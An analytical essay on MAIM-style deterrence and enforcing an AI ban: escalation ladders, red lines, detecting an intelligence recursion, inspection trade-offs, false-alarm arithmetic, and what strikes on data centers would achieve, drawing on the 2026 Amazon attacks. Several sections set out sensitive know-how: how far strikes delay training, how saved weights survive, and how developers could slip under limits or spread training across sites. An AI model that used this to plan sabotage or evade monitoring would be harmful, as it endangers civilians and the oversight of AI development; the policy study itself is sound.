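The authors list several conditions for keeping MAIM from turning into a war.

Each side has to understand the escalation ladder and know that the other understands it too. If the power failed at a Chinese AI data center during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese leaders might take it as a warning about AI, provided they knew that the United States treats sabotage of AI projects as a limited step. Otherwise, they might take it as the start of an invasion or a wider cyberattack. The two governments would need to have discussed this long before the outage.

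Large data centers should be in remote places, just as the superpowers put many of their nuclear missiles far from cities. An attack would then kill fewer people and be less likely to provoke a furious response. Companies have other priorities, such as cheap power and fast connections, and the world's largest concentration of data centers is in the suburbs of Washington, D.C.

States should also avoid hardening their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A government that buried its data centers under a mountain might just be protecting them, but it would look as if it were preparing to race. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar logic in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting missile defenses so that each would remain vulnerable to the other. Having chips that are easy to destroy is a drawback of joining MIRI's treaty, but under MAIM it helps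 keep the peace.

This condition fits awkwardly with another part of the strategy. "Superintelligence Strategy" also calls for companies to guard their models like classified intelligence so that terrorists can't steal them. Companies can do that without burying their buildings, but many of the measures that keep out thieves will also keep out foreign spies and saboteurs. A rival that can no longer see or reach a project may feel pressure to choose a more violent option.

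Transparency could relieve some of that pressure. A state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would help it distinguish a bid for dominance from a data center that answers customers' questions. "Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that AI systems might do some of the inspections by examining a developer's code on site and reporting only whether it complied. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states could verify where chips are. These measures don't settle exactly which activity should trigger sabotage, and critics doubt that states could recognize a recursion in time.

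Finally, the strategy includes controls on smuggling, because chips must be kept from people on whom deterrence would not work. An extremist group that doesn't mind losing its data center, or doesn't believe anyone will find it, has no reason to hold back.

### A forecast and a policy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that powerful states will sabotage any rival that gets close to superintelligence, whether or not anyone endorses the idea. They say MAIM already describes the position the AI superpowers are in. They recommend that governments accept this and make it safer by publishing the escalation ladder, discussing red lines and allowing inspections. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), starts from the same forecast, that fear for their own survival will lead states to stop rivals by force.

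Some evidence supports the forecast. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it. They also cite American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb in the 1940s, and it considered attacking China's nuclear program before China's first test in 1964 but did not. No government has publicly admitted to sabotaging a leading AI company to slow it down. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, citing the journalist Robert Wright, asked why adversaries hadn't done so, since a rational adversary should act before the American lead grows. The reader suggested that they might expect to steal the results. It is also possible that they don't expect superintelligence soon, or that they have acted and nobody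 has noticed.

The defense of MAIM depends on the forecast that states will sabotage each other's AI projects anyway. Critics worry that bad intelligence or a sudden breakthrough could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM, so a shared escalation ladder can only reduce them. That is persuasive if the forecast is right. If states would otherwise have left each other's projects alone, a policy that defines when sabotage is normal could create some of the danger it is supposed to manage.

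### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Mutual assured AI malfunction works differently from mutual assured destruction, despite the similar name. Mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of a second strike, or retaliation, which succeeds if nobody ever has to carry it out. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in a commentary on AGI and deterrence, credit that threat with helping to keep the superpowers from total war.

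Under MAIM, states would act before they are attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote in their 2025 reply that MAIM rests on "preemption." Most of the actions they have in mind would usually be called preventive rather than preemptive, but they would dispute that description. In their view, other states would reasonably see one country alone having superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, and a bid for total dominance could itself be an act of war.

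Because MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation, it requires AI projects that can't survive an attack, whereas nuclear deterrence requires weapons that can. A successful act of sabotage could leave MAIM intact and even strengthen it, provided that the victim didn't start a war, while a nuclear exchange would mean that deterrence had failed catastrophically. MAIM is also meant to last for a shorter time than nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that it would hold off dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a more verifiable regime.

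Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM does not need attribution, meaning that the victim need not know who was responsible. A nuclear power has to know whom to retaliate against, but a developer may give up on a project that keeps failing even if it can't identify the saboteur. That is true, but they also want early sabotage to warn the developer that it has crossed a line. A company that blames a software bug will miss the warning and start again. Anonymous sabotage can slow a project down, but to work as a warning it has to be recognizable as deliberate, and that exposes the saboteur to reprisals.

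### How MAIM differs from enforcing a ban

A party enforcing MIRI's treaty and a state acting under MAIM might disable the same data center for different reasons, but they would often choose different targets.

| | MAIM | Enforcing a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Any rival with the means, on its own judgment | A party to the treaty, under its rules |
| Against what | A rival's bid for AI dominance, especially an intelligence recursion | Any forbidden training run or chip cluster |
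| For whose benefit | Mainly the acting state's security | All parties, and humanity if superintelligence would be uncontrollable |
| For how long | Some years, until a more verifiable regime replaces it | Until the parties end the ban |
| What the acting state may develop | Advanced AI, short of its own bid for dominance | Only what the ban allows everyone |

Arden, the invented country with 20,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse, is clearly violating the draft treaty. Under MAIM, nobody would have much reason to act against it, since it could not overtake the United States or China with that many chips. If a leading American company with far more chips began a recursion under the most careful safety program anyone had devised, the treaty would forbid the training regardless of the safeguards. Under MAIM, China would also want to disable it, but partly because the safeguards might work and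 leave the United States in control.

MAIM also does nothing to stop rivals from advancing together. If the United States and China built ever more capable systems at the same speed, neither would be seeking dominance over the other, and each might leave the other alone. They could even agree to build superintelligence jointly. A supporter of a ban who believes superintelligence would kill everyone would regard that as a complete failure.

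MAIM, however, can begin without a treaty. No government has to persuade a legislature to outlaw work that its biggest companies do every day, and two rivals that distrust each other can start with capabilities they already have. In MIRI's draft, force upholds an existing treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja instead expect force to come first and push states toward a treaty, because both sides would prefer inspections to a constant fear of sabotage. They call the ladder, transparency and verification "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements, which could include a ban, though they don't promise one.

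### The case against a moratorium without force

In the 2025 paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium, in which states would stop AI development immediately or when tests revealed dangerous abilities such as hacking. They point out that armed forces want those abilities. Military leaders might therefore welcome a test result that alarmed safety researchers, such as evidence that a model could break into military networks.

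They think a signed treaty would not be enough if nobody could check it, because each side would suspect the other of working in secret and would keep working too. They also conclude that states would break such a treaty unless threatened with force, and that some would then start an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja say more gently that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt without a way to detect and stop violations.

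The history of biological weapons gives this argument some support. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention that banned them, which had no inspections, and then ran an enormous secret weapons program. But the Soviet case shows a lack of verification more clearly than a lack of force. The argument is against trusting promises, so a supporter of an enforced ban could accept all of it. It doesn't count against MIRI's drafts, which include both verification and force.

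### The Stokes report and Chinese data centers

In August 2026 the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* brought the idea of attacking AI projects to a much wider audience. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, is deputy director of the think tank's Indo-Pacific security program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report is about AGI, a lower threshold than superintelligence. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting that it will arrive, and asks what the United States and China would do.

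CNAS lists nine recommendations. The controversial one calls for a scenario exercise to explore "when and how" Washington might act to keep China from building AGI. Others include discussing AGI with China through diplomatic channels and creating a better system for tracking how close anyone is to building it.

RAND runs a series of scenario exercises, which are structured rehearsals of a crisis, called Day After AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how participants receive a scenario in which AI has caused an acute national security or economic crisis, and how someone playing the national security advisor leads them through its implications. Such an exercise might persuade officials that bombing data centers would be disastrous, but the recommendation's wording, "when and how," seems to imply that there could be an occasion to intervene.

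Stokes went further in the body of the report, writing that if China were close to AGI, perhaps after a surprise breakthrough, the US government should consider extreme measures, including strikes on data centers before China reached it. At a public online event on September 3, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

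Stokes was open about the danger. He suggested that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*), but he said bombing would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war (quoted on a French technology site in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes*).

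Much of this was lost as the story spread. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), was fair, since Stokes did urge the government to consider strikes. Within a week, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) phrased the idea as an instruction. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident monitor, presented a proposal to study strikes as a proposal to carry them out.

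Guancha's *"Extremely Reckless": US Think Tank Proposes Attacking Chinese Data Centers* (2026) gave Chinese readers a similar version, presenting the report as using a hypothetical technology to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure. Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, warned that China would answer with missiles against the American mainland, according to the Taiwanese outlet SETN's *Washington Think Tank Urges White House to "Consider Military Strike"*. Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government. But Chinese readers took a suggestion for an exercise as something close to a threat, which is a small example of why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to discuss the ladder directly.

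In other ways, Stokes's scenario is a poor fit even for MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss "AGI" as too vague a threshold to guide a rival's behavior, and Stokes himself doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. If he is right, the main reason to risk war to stop AGI is much weaker.

His scenario is even further from enforcing a ban. The United States would be attacking China for something American companies were also trying to do, and China would have broken no shared rule. Another of the nine recommendations is that the United States be ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets AGI first, which shows that the purpose is for the United States to have AGI.

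## Knowing when to act: red lines, detection and time

Stokes wanted American agencies to start working out what intelligence would justify an attack on a Chinese AI project. Anyone enforcing a ban by force would face the same problem. They would have to detect the forbidden activity, confirm it, and act before the developer finished. The difficulty depends largely on the red line, the activity that a state says will trigger its response.

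In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis gives three conditions for a good red line. A rival must be unable to get the dangerous technology without crossing it, and other states must be able to explain the line clearly in advance and see when the rival crosses it. The main proposed red lines vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Red line | Visibility from outside | When enforcers might notice | How a developer could edge toward it |
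|---|---|---|---|
| Chip cluster above a given size | High for large clusters, low for small ones | Months before training, if they spot construction | Build several clusters just under the limit |
| Training run above a limit | Low without records from the chips | During training or afterwards | Get more ability from the same compute |
| Intelligence recursion | Very low without access to the developer | Late, and perhaps too late | Hand research over to AI a little at a time |

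### From chips to recursion

A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can see. A cluster of 16, the limit in MIRI's drafts, fits in two servers and draws about 20 kilowatts, so enforcers would have to find it through sales records or informants. Missing one would matter little, because it would need years to complete a forbidden training run. Inspectors inside a building can count the chips, whatever the owner says they are for. But a limit on the number of chips also applies to people who want them for something harmless.

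A training run is harder to detect, because a data center that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' questions. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint body would compare those records with chip inventories. This could reveal a large run before it finished. But better algorithms would let developers do more with runs below the declared size, and a model can also gain abilities without further training if it uses more compute on each answer. Daley therefore regards training compute as a useful warning sign for now, but not as a permanent measure of what AI can do.

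In an intelligence recursion, AI could take over a company's research while the same chips ran in the same buildings as before. Satellites couldn't detect the change, though somebody inside the company might know about it. The change might also have no clear starting date, since AI could write most of the code one year, design most of the experiments the next, and need a little less supervision each month. Abecassis compares this to "salami slicing" in disputes over Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response.

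Drawing the red line slightly earlier, at models that could carry out a recursion, doesn't help much. A model that is better at programming in general will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended that. Developers can't reliably predict a new model's abilities, and they often find ways to extend them after training. A foreign government would have to judge those abilities from outside.

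### How much time a recursion would leave

Abecassis argues that a recursion is about the latest point at which anyone could react. A company might go from using AI to write software, which rivals would tolerate, to having a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Some people think this could happen too fast for rivals to identify and stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja take this objection to assume that a recursion would last days to weeks. They reply that most projections put superintelligence months to years after the start of a recursion, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

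Rivals, however, can use only the time left after they notice the recursion. If a recursion takes six months and a foreign intelligence agency needs four months to recognize it, two months remain to confirm the finding, warn the developer and try milder measures. Sanctions would have little effect in that time. If the recursion takes three weeks, the agency will probably learn about it afterwards. Only a recursion lasting years would leave time for all the steps in the draft treaty.

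Hendrycks and Khoja also reply that red lines don't have to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem reluctant to test the threshold. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Rivals could start with a rough red line and clarify it through regular talks.

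The comparison with cyberattacks is only partly convincing. If a cyberattack shut down the American power grid, everyone would know that something had happened, and the uncertainty would be about the response. With a recursion, the two sides might disagree about whether anything had happened. A vague threat may still keep a cautious government well back from the red line, but it is less useful to a frightened government deciding when to attack.

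Inspections would help, but Abecassis argues that MAIM's plan to demand them by threatening sabotage is circular. The threat is credible only if a state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and it needs the inspections to do that. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

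Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, and accept a delay in some of AI's benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja say that inspections could help states commit to earlier red lines if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as one. The two sides then disagree mostly about whether states can get inspections before they have a red line they can monitor.

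### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. Anthropic gave it internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that the public had until then depended mainly on the companies themselves for such details.

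METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

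If a treaty had set its red line at a doubling of the pace of progress, METR could not have said whether Anthropic had crossed it, even after eleven weeks with the company's cooperation. Anthropic had been unsure about a similar threshold of its own. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of a company document in August said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2," while the private version said it was plausible that the overall factor was above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

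Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published assessment, saying it could help other developers move faster. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions in November, the company's head of UK and Ireland declined to supply the missing material but accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). Governments therefore have to take METR's conclusions largely on trust, and a rival government may be unwilling to do so.

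A rival watching only Anthropic's commercial products would have seen even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The acceleration becomes clear when the company's internal models are included.

Spies might steal the evidence that Anthropic redacted, but it might still be inconclusive. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. A full recursion, with thousands of AI systems working unsupervised, should be easier to recognize than a partial speedup, but by then there would be much less time to act.

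### Why rivals may misread each other

Jason Ross Arnold, a critic of MAIM, argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, compute and data centers are the easiest things to watch, but that progress also comes from better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending far less than its American competitors. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said DeepSeek had surprised them.

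DeepSeek is weaker evidence against limits on chips than it seems. The company reported training the model underlying R1 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Its published figures imply about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the limit in MIRI's drafts. Those drafts would have forbidden both the cluster and the training run, no matter how clever the algorithms were. The episode is much stronger evidence against a red line based on what a model can do, since officials had underestimated how much DeepSeek could get out of its hardware.

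Arnold also thinks that intelligence agencies would struggle to keep up with a sudden breakthrough, or with a dozen or more American developers and their many sites. A spy who steals a copy of a model to find out how dangerous it is could also help their own country catch up. The country being spied on might spread false information to make its progress look slower.

These difficulties can produce two kinds of error. In a false positive, Washington might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was racing to build superintelligence. In a false negative, Washington might miss a new design that put China far ahead. Arnold fears that each government would consider a false negative so much worse that it would attack on weak evidence, and that each would know the other was thinking the same way.

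In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that miscalculation is most likely during a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race might be safer. A ban would prolong that period, perhaps for decades, so its supporters need inspections that remove much of the ambiguity.

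### What inspections would cost

In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year while Washington wanted seven. These numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government would accept, not a seismological calculation, and every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

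Inspectors of AI data centers could also learn a lot that is unrelated to violations. To check the size of a training run, they might want to know how many chips a site has, how the chips are connected and how busy they are. This information could reveal how quickly a country can mobilize its compute and which buildings are used for military work. A government that fears such leaks will restrict access, which leaves its rival less certain and more likely to demand more. AI makes this worse, because it can extract more secrets from the same records.

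Politicians who dislike an agreement can exploit any remaining doubt about whether violations would be detected. Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but digging the cavity and hiding the work would have been difficult. Opponents of a ban on superintelligence could likewise keep proposing ways to hide a training run, and no inspector could rule out all of them.

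Daley's imagined agreement lets both countries keep developing AI and only gives each warning of what the other is doing. A ban backed by force would make disclosure riskier, because the records that prove compliance would also show the enforcers which buildings to bomb. But developers would have fewer legitimate secrets to protect under a ban, because nobody could lawfully train a very large model.

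Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in an arms control "dead zone." Its civilian and military uses are often identical, so inspecting one exposes the other. Governments often refuse such exposure even for simpler weapons. Nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University. Daley suggests that the two sides start by testing monitoring methods together to learn what each method detects and what sensitive information it exposes. Scientists did this for two decades before the 1996 nuclear test ban, but an agreement on AI could not wait that long.

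### Most alarms could be false

Even accurate intelligence can be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose that agencies are watching 2,000 suspected sites, and that 1 percent of them, or 20, are really breaking the ban. The agencies flag 90 percent of the violators, which is 18 sites. They also mistakenly flag 5 percent of the 1,980 innocent sites, which is 99. Of the 117 flagged sites, only 18 are guilty, or about 15 percent. The same calculation in terms of probabilities is

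(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

The agencies are right about 95 percent of all the sites, but a government that bombed a flagged site would probably hit an innocent one, because innocent sites are so much more common. The agencies could try to miss fewer violators by treating weaker evidence as suspicious. But if they then flagged 99 percent of violators and 20 percent of innocent sites, fewer than 5 percent of the flagged sites would be guilty. With the original 95 percent accuracy, a flagged site would be guilty two times out of three if 10 percent of the suspected sites were violating.

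Now suppose that inspectors visit all 117 flagged sites. They recognize a violation 95 percent of the time and wrongly report one at 1 percent of innocent sites. They will catch about 17 of the 18 violators and wrongly report about one innocent site, so a site that fails inspection has about a 95 percent chance of being a violator. A flagged site that passes has less than a 1 percent chance of being one. The two violators that the agencies never flagged are still undiscovered.

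Some hosts will refuse inspection. If 90 percent of violators do so, along with 20 percent of innocent sites, which may have military or commercial secrets to protect, about 16 guilty sites and 20 innocent ones will stay closed. A refusal therefore raises the chance of guilt from 15 percent to only about 45 percent. A refusal by a party to the draft treaty would be more suspicious than this, because the treaty obliges parties, but not outsiders, to admit inspectors within a day.

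Even someone who accepts Yudkowsky's view of the danger has a strong reason to inspect first if there is time. If they believe that one missed violation would kill everyone, they might think a 15 percent chance is enough to justify a strike. But the same reasoning would apply to all 117 sites, so the enforcers would have to bomb 99 innocent ones, some of them possibly in nuclear-armed countries.

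The calculation also assumes that the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the agencies'. A second opinion from an agency that relies on the same informant adds very little.

### Iraq in 2003

American and British leaders had reason to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 Gulf War inspectors discovered that its nuclear program was much further along than Western agencies had believed, which left analysts anxious not to miss another. UN inspectors left the country in 1998, and in October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program.

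Some of the evidence was ambiguous. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were for enriching uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were better suited to artillery rockets. Other evidence was false. An Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. When Secretary of State Colin Powell presented this claim to the UN Security Council in February 2003, he cited other sources who supported it, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labeled one of them a fabricator. Curveball later admitted that he had lied.

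Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found some missiles that exceeded the permitted range but no stockpiles of forbidden weapons. Hans Blix, their leader, said intelligence tips had led them to anything in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. On March 7, 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion began, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear program, and Blix told the Security Council the remaining work would take months.

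Iraq was like a flagged site in the invented example that was doing well under inspection. But many officials expected Iraq to hide its weapons skillfully, so they treated empty sites as a sign of good concealment. Once a government reasons this way, inspections can't make it think guilt is less likely. The American-led team that searched the country after the invasion concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, and that Saddam Hussein had encouraged some doubt about his weapons to deter Iran. An innocent government with a dangerous neighbor might have the same reason to be vague about its AI.

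A large cluster of chips is easier to find than a hidden stock of anthrax, but enforcers might have less time to look. Blix was asking for months in Iraq, which had been under sanctions for more than a decade. Enforcers of a ban might first hear of a violation when a training run was only a few weeks from completion, and that is a strong argument for drawing the red line at the chips.

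## What destroying data centers would achieve

Even if enforcers find a forbidden cluster in time and destroy it, the developer can rebuild, so a strike would only delay the project. The strike's value would depend on how long the delay lasted and what the enforcers did in that time. A year might be enough to negotiate inspections or stop the developer from getting more chips. If the developer resumed training elsewhere within a month, the enforcers would have risked a war for little gain.

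### How concentrated the chips are

In November 2026 the largest known AI data center was an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. It could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computers. Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, could supply about 946, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, about 824. The research group Epoch AI estimated these figures from satellite images, permits and company documents in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and thinks about 80 percent of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

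Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s and cost about $35.8 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. At the training speed assumed earlier, the whole site could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under 40 minutes and 10²⁶ in less than three days.

China's known sites are much smaller than Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 in January 2026. Chinese companies would also struggle to replace what they lost. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its 2028 domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Despite its smaller size, Horinger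 could still pass the treaty's limit in under nine hours and reach 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks.

Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but they spread it over many buildings. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44 percent of the world's AI compute, an average of about half a percent each. Destroying all 86 would leave more than half of the world's AI compute intact.

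The effect of a single strike would depend on how many large data centers the target had. A small country might have only one. Anthropic uses six of the large sites in Epoch AI's data, so losing one would leave it with five others.

How fast the owner could rebuild would also vary. SpaceXAI began clearing land next to an existing building for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and had 278,000 H100-equivalents running there less than eight months later. Huawei took 20 months to open its first building at Horinger and nearly three years to reach 81,000 H100-equivalents. Both companies could get chips throughout, whereas a state under an embargo might put up a new building in a year but have no chips to install.

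### What would survive a strike

The most valuable product of a training run is a file containing the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

Developers save copies of the model's weights throughout a training run, because chips fail often and nobody wants to start over. If one of those copies is in another building, a strike erases only the training done since that copy was saved. The developer also keeps its algorithms and training data if it has stored copies elsewhere, and most of its researchers probably work in offices far from the data center.

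Suppose a strike interrupts a 100-day run on day 60. If the developer can move to a second site with half the computing power, the remaining 40 days of work will take 80, so the model will be late by 40 days plus the time the move takes. If the developer has no other site but can buy chips, the delay will probably be between eight months and three years, judging by Colossus 2 and Horinger. If it can't buy chips, the delay could last as long as the embargo.

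Arden, the invented country with 20,000 smuggled chips, would be in the last position. If a strike destroyed those chips and it smuggled in another 500, it could still break the treaty's limit in about two months, but it would need almost 16 years to reach 10²⁶. In a case like this, a strike might end any real danger even though the weights, the staff and the intention to cheat had survived.

Destroying the data center after training is complete would not destroy the model. The developer could still run it on other chips, and enforcers would have to find every copy of the weights.

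### The attacks on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third data center, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting (Fortune, 2026). The Uptime Institute, which advises the data center industry, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

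Amazon divides each cloud region into zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so a region can keep working if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, along with one in Bahrain. Several of the Emirates' largest banks reported disruptions, as did two payments firms and Careem, a ride and delivery service.

Amazon underestimated how long recovery would take. It first expected to restore connections to one zone within several hours, then said recovery would take at least a day, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. By April 30 it expected to need several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On September 15 it announced that it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirati zones.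 By then, most customers had restored their services in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline. Cruise missiles had also struck the Bahrain site months after the drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

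The episode shows that cheap weapons can put an unfortified data center out of use for more than six months. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quoted someone asking who would insure a $20 billion facility in the region when a $5,000 drone could take it out.

The damage to Amazon's data centers is weaker evidence about AI training. A developer can pause a training run and continue it later, whereas banking apps fail as soon as their servers stop. Amazon also had little reason to hurry repairs in a war zone when it could move customers to other continents. A government desperate to finish a model might have worked much faster. But a developer that loses 100,000 connected chips needs another large cluster, while a bank can run its software on ordinary servers almost anywhere.

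The attacks did not persuade the Emirates to give up on AI. In May, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) called it misguided to treat the attacks as the end of the region's ambitions. By September, Emirati officials were redesigning their largest project to survive an attack.

### Burying data centers

The Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. It will now probably become a network of data centers around the country, some of them underground, according to Reuters' sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials were also considering interceptors to stop drones and missiles, blast-resistant concrete, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going as planned. Reuters could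 not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would take.

*Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports estimates from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas. Hall estimates that an underground data center in the United States would cost more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as one above ground, and take more than three years to build, compared with one and a half to three years on the surface. He is not a neutral source, but a determined government could afford those prices. An underground shelter the size of an average data center might cost $200 million, excluding power, cooling and servers. Ten of them would add less than 6 percent to the cost of Colossus 2.

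The lost time would matter more to a company in a race than to a state defying a ban. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for three years, the largest site would have about 35 times as much computing power as today's, and a bunker designed to match today's record would be far behind when it opened. Few companies build underground. But a state defying a ban might not be racing anyone, because everyone else would have stopped, so it could accept the delay.

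A large project would still be detectable if it were buried. Satellites could see the excavation, and the finished site would have to bring in hundreds of megawatts of power and get rid of the heat. Burial would mainly reduce the number of countries able to enforce the ban. For example, in June 2025 the United States attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow, which is inside a mountain, with a bomb that no other country has.

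### Spreading training over many sites

A developer could instead divide a training run among distant data centers. Each site gets a copy of the model and a share of each batch of data, then calculates how the weights should change. The sites combine their results and apply the same update to every copy before starting the next batch. This is difficult because the sites have to exchange an enormous amount of information every few seconds.

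Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examined a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, which would use about ten times the power of today's largest site. It split the work among 23 data centers in the eastern United States, linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber-optic cable. The data centers would take about five seconds to process each batch and less than a quarter of a second to exchange results. In the worst case, the exchanges would add five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

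Companies already spread training across multiple data centers on a smaller scale. Google divided the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the method on a large model using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of one company coordinating a run across many sites. Epoch expects developers to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, since long connections can fail and getting permits for many sites is inconvenient. Epoch did not consider the risk of attack, which would give developers a strong reason to use many sites despite these drawbacks.

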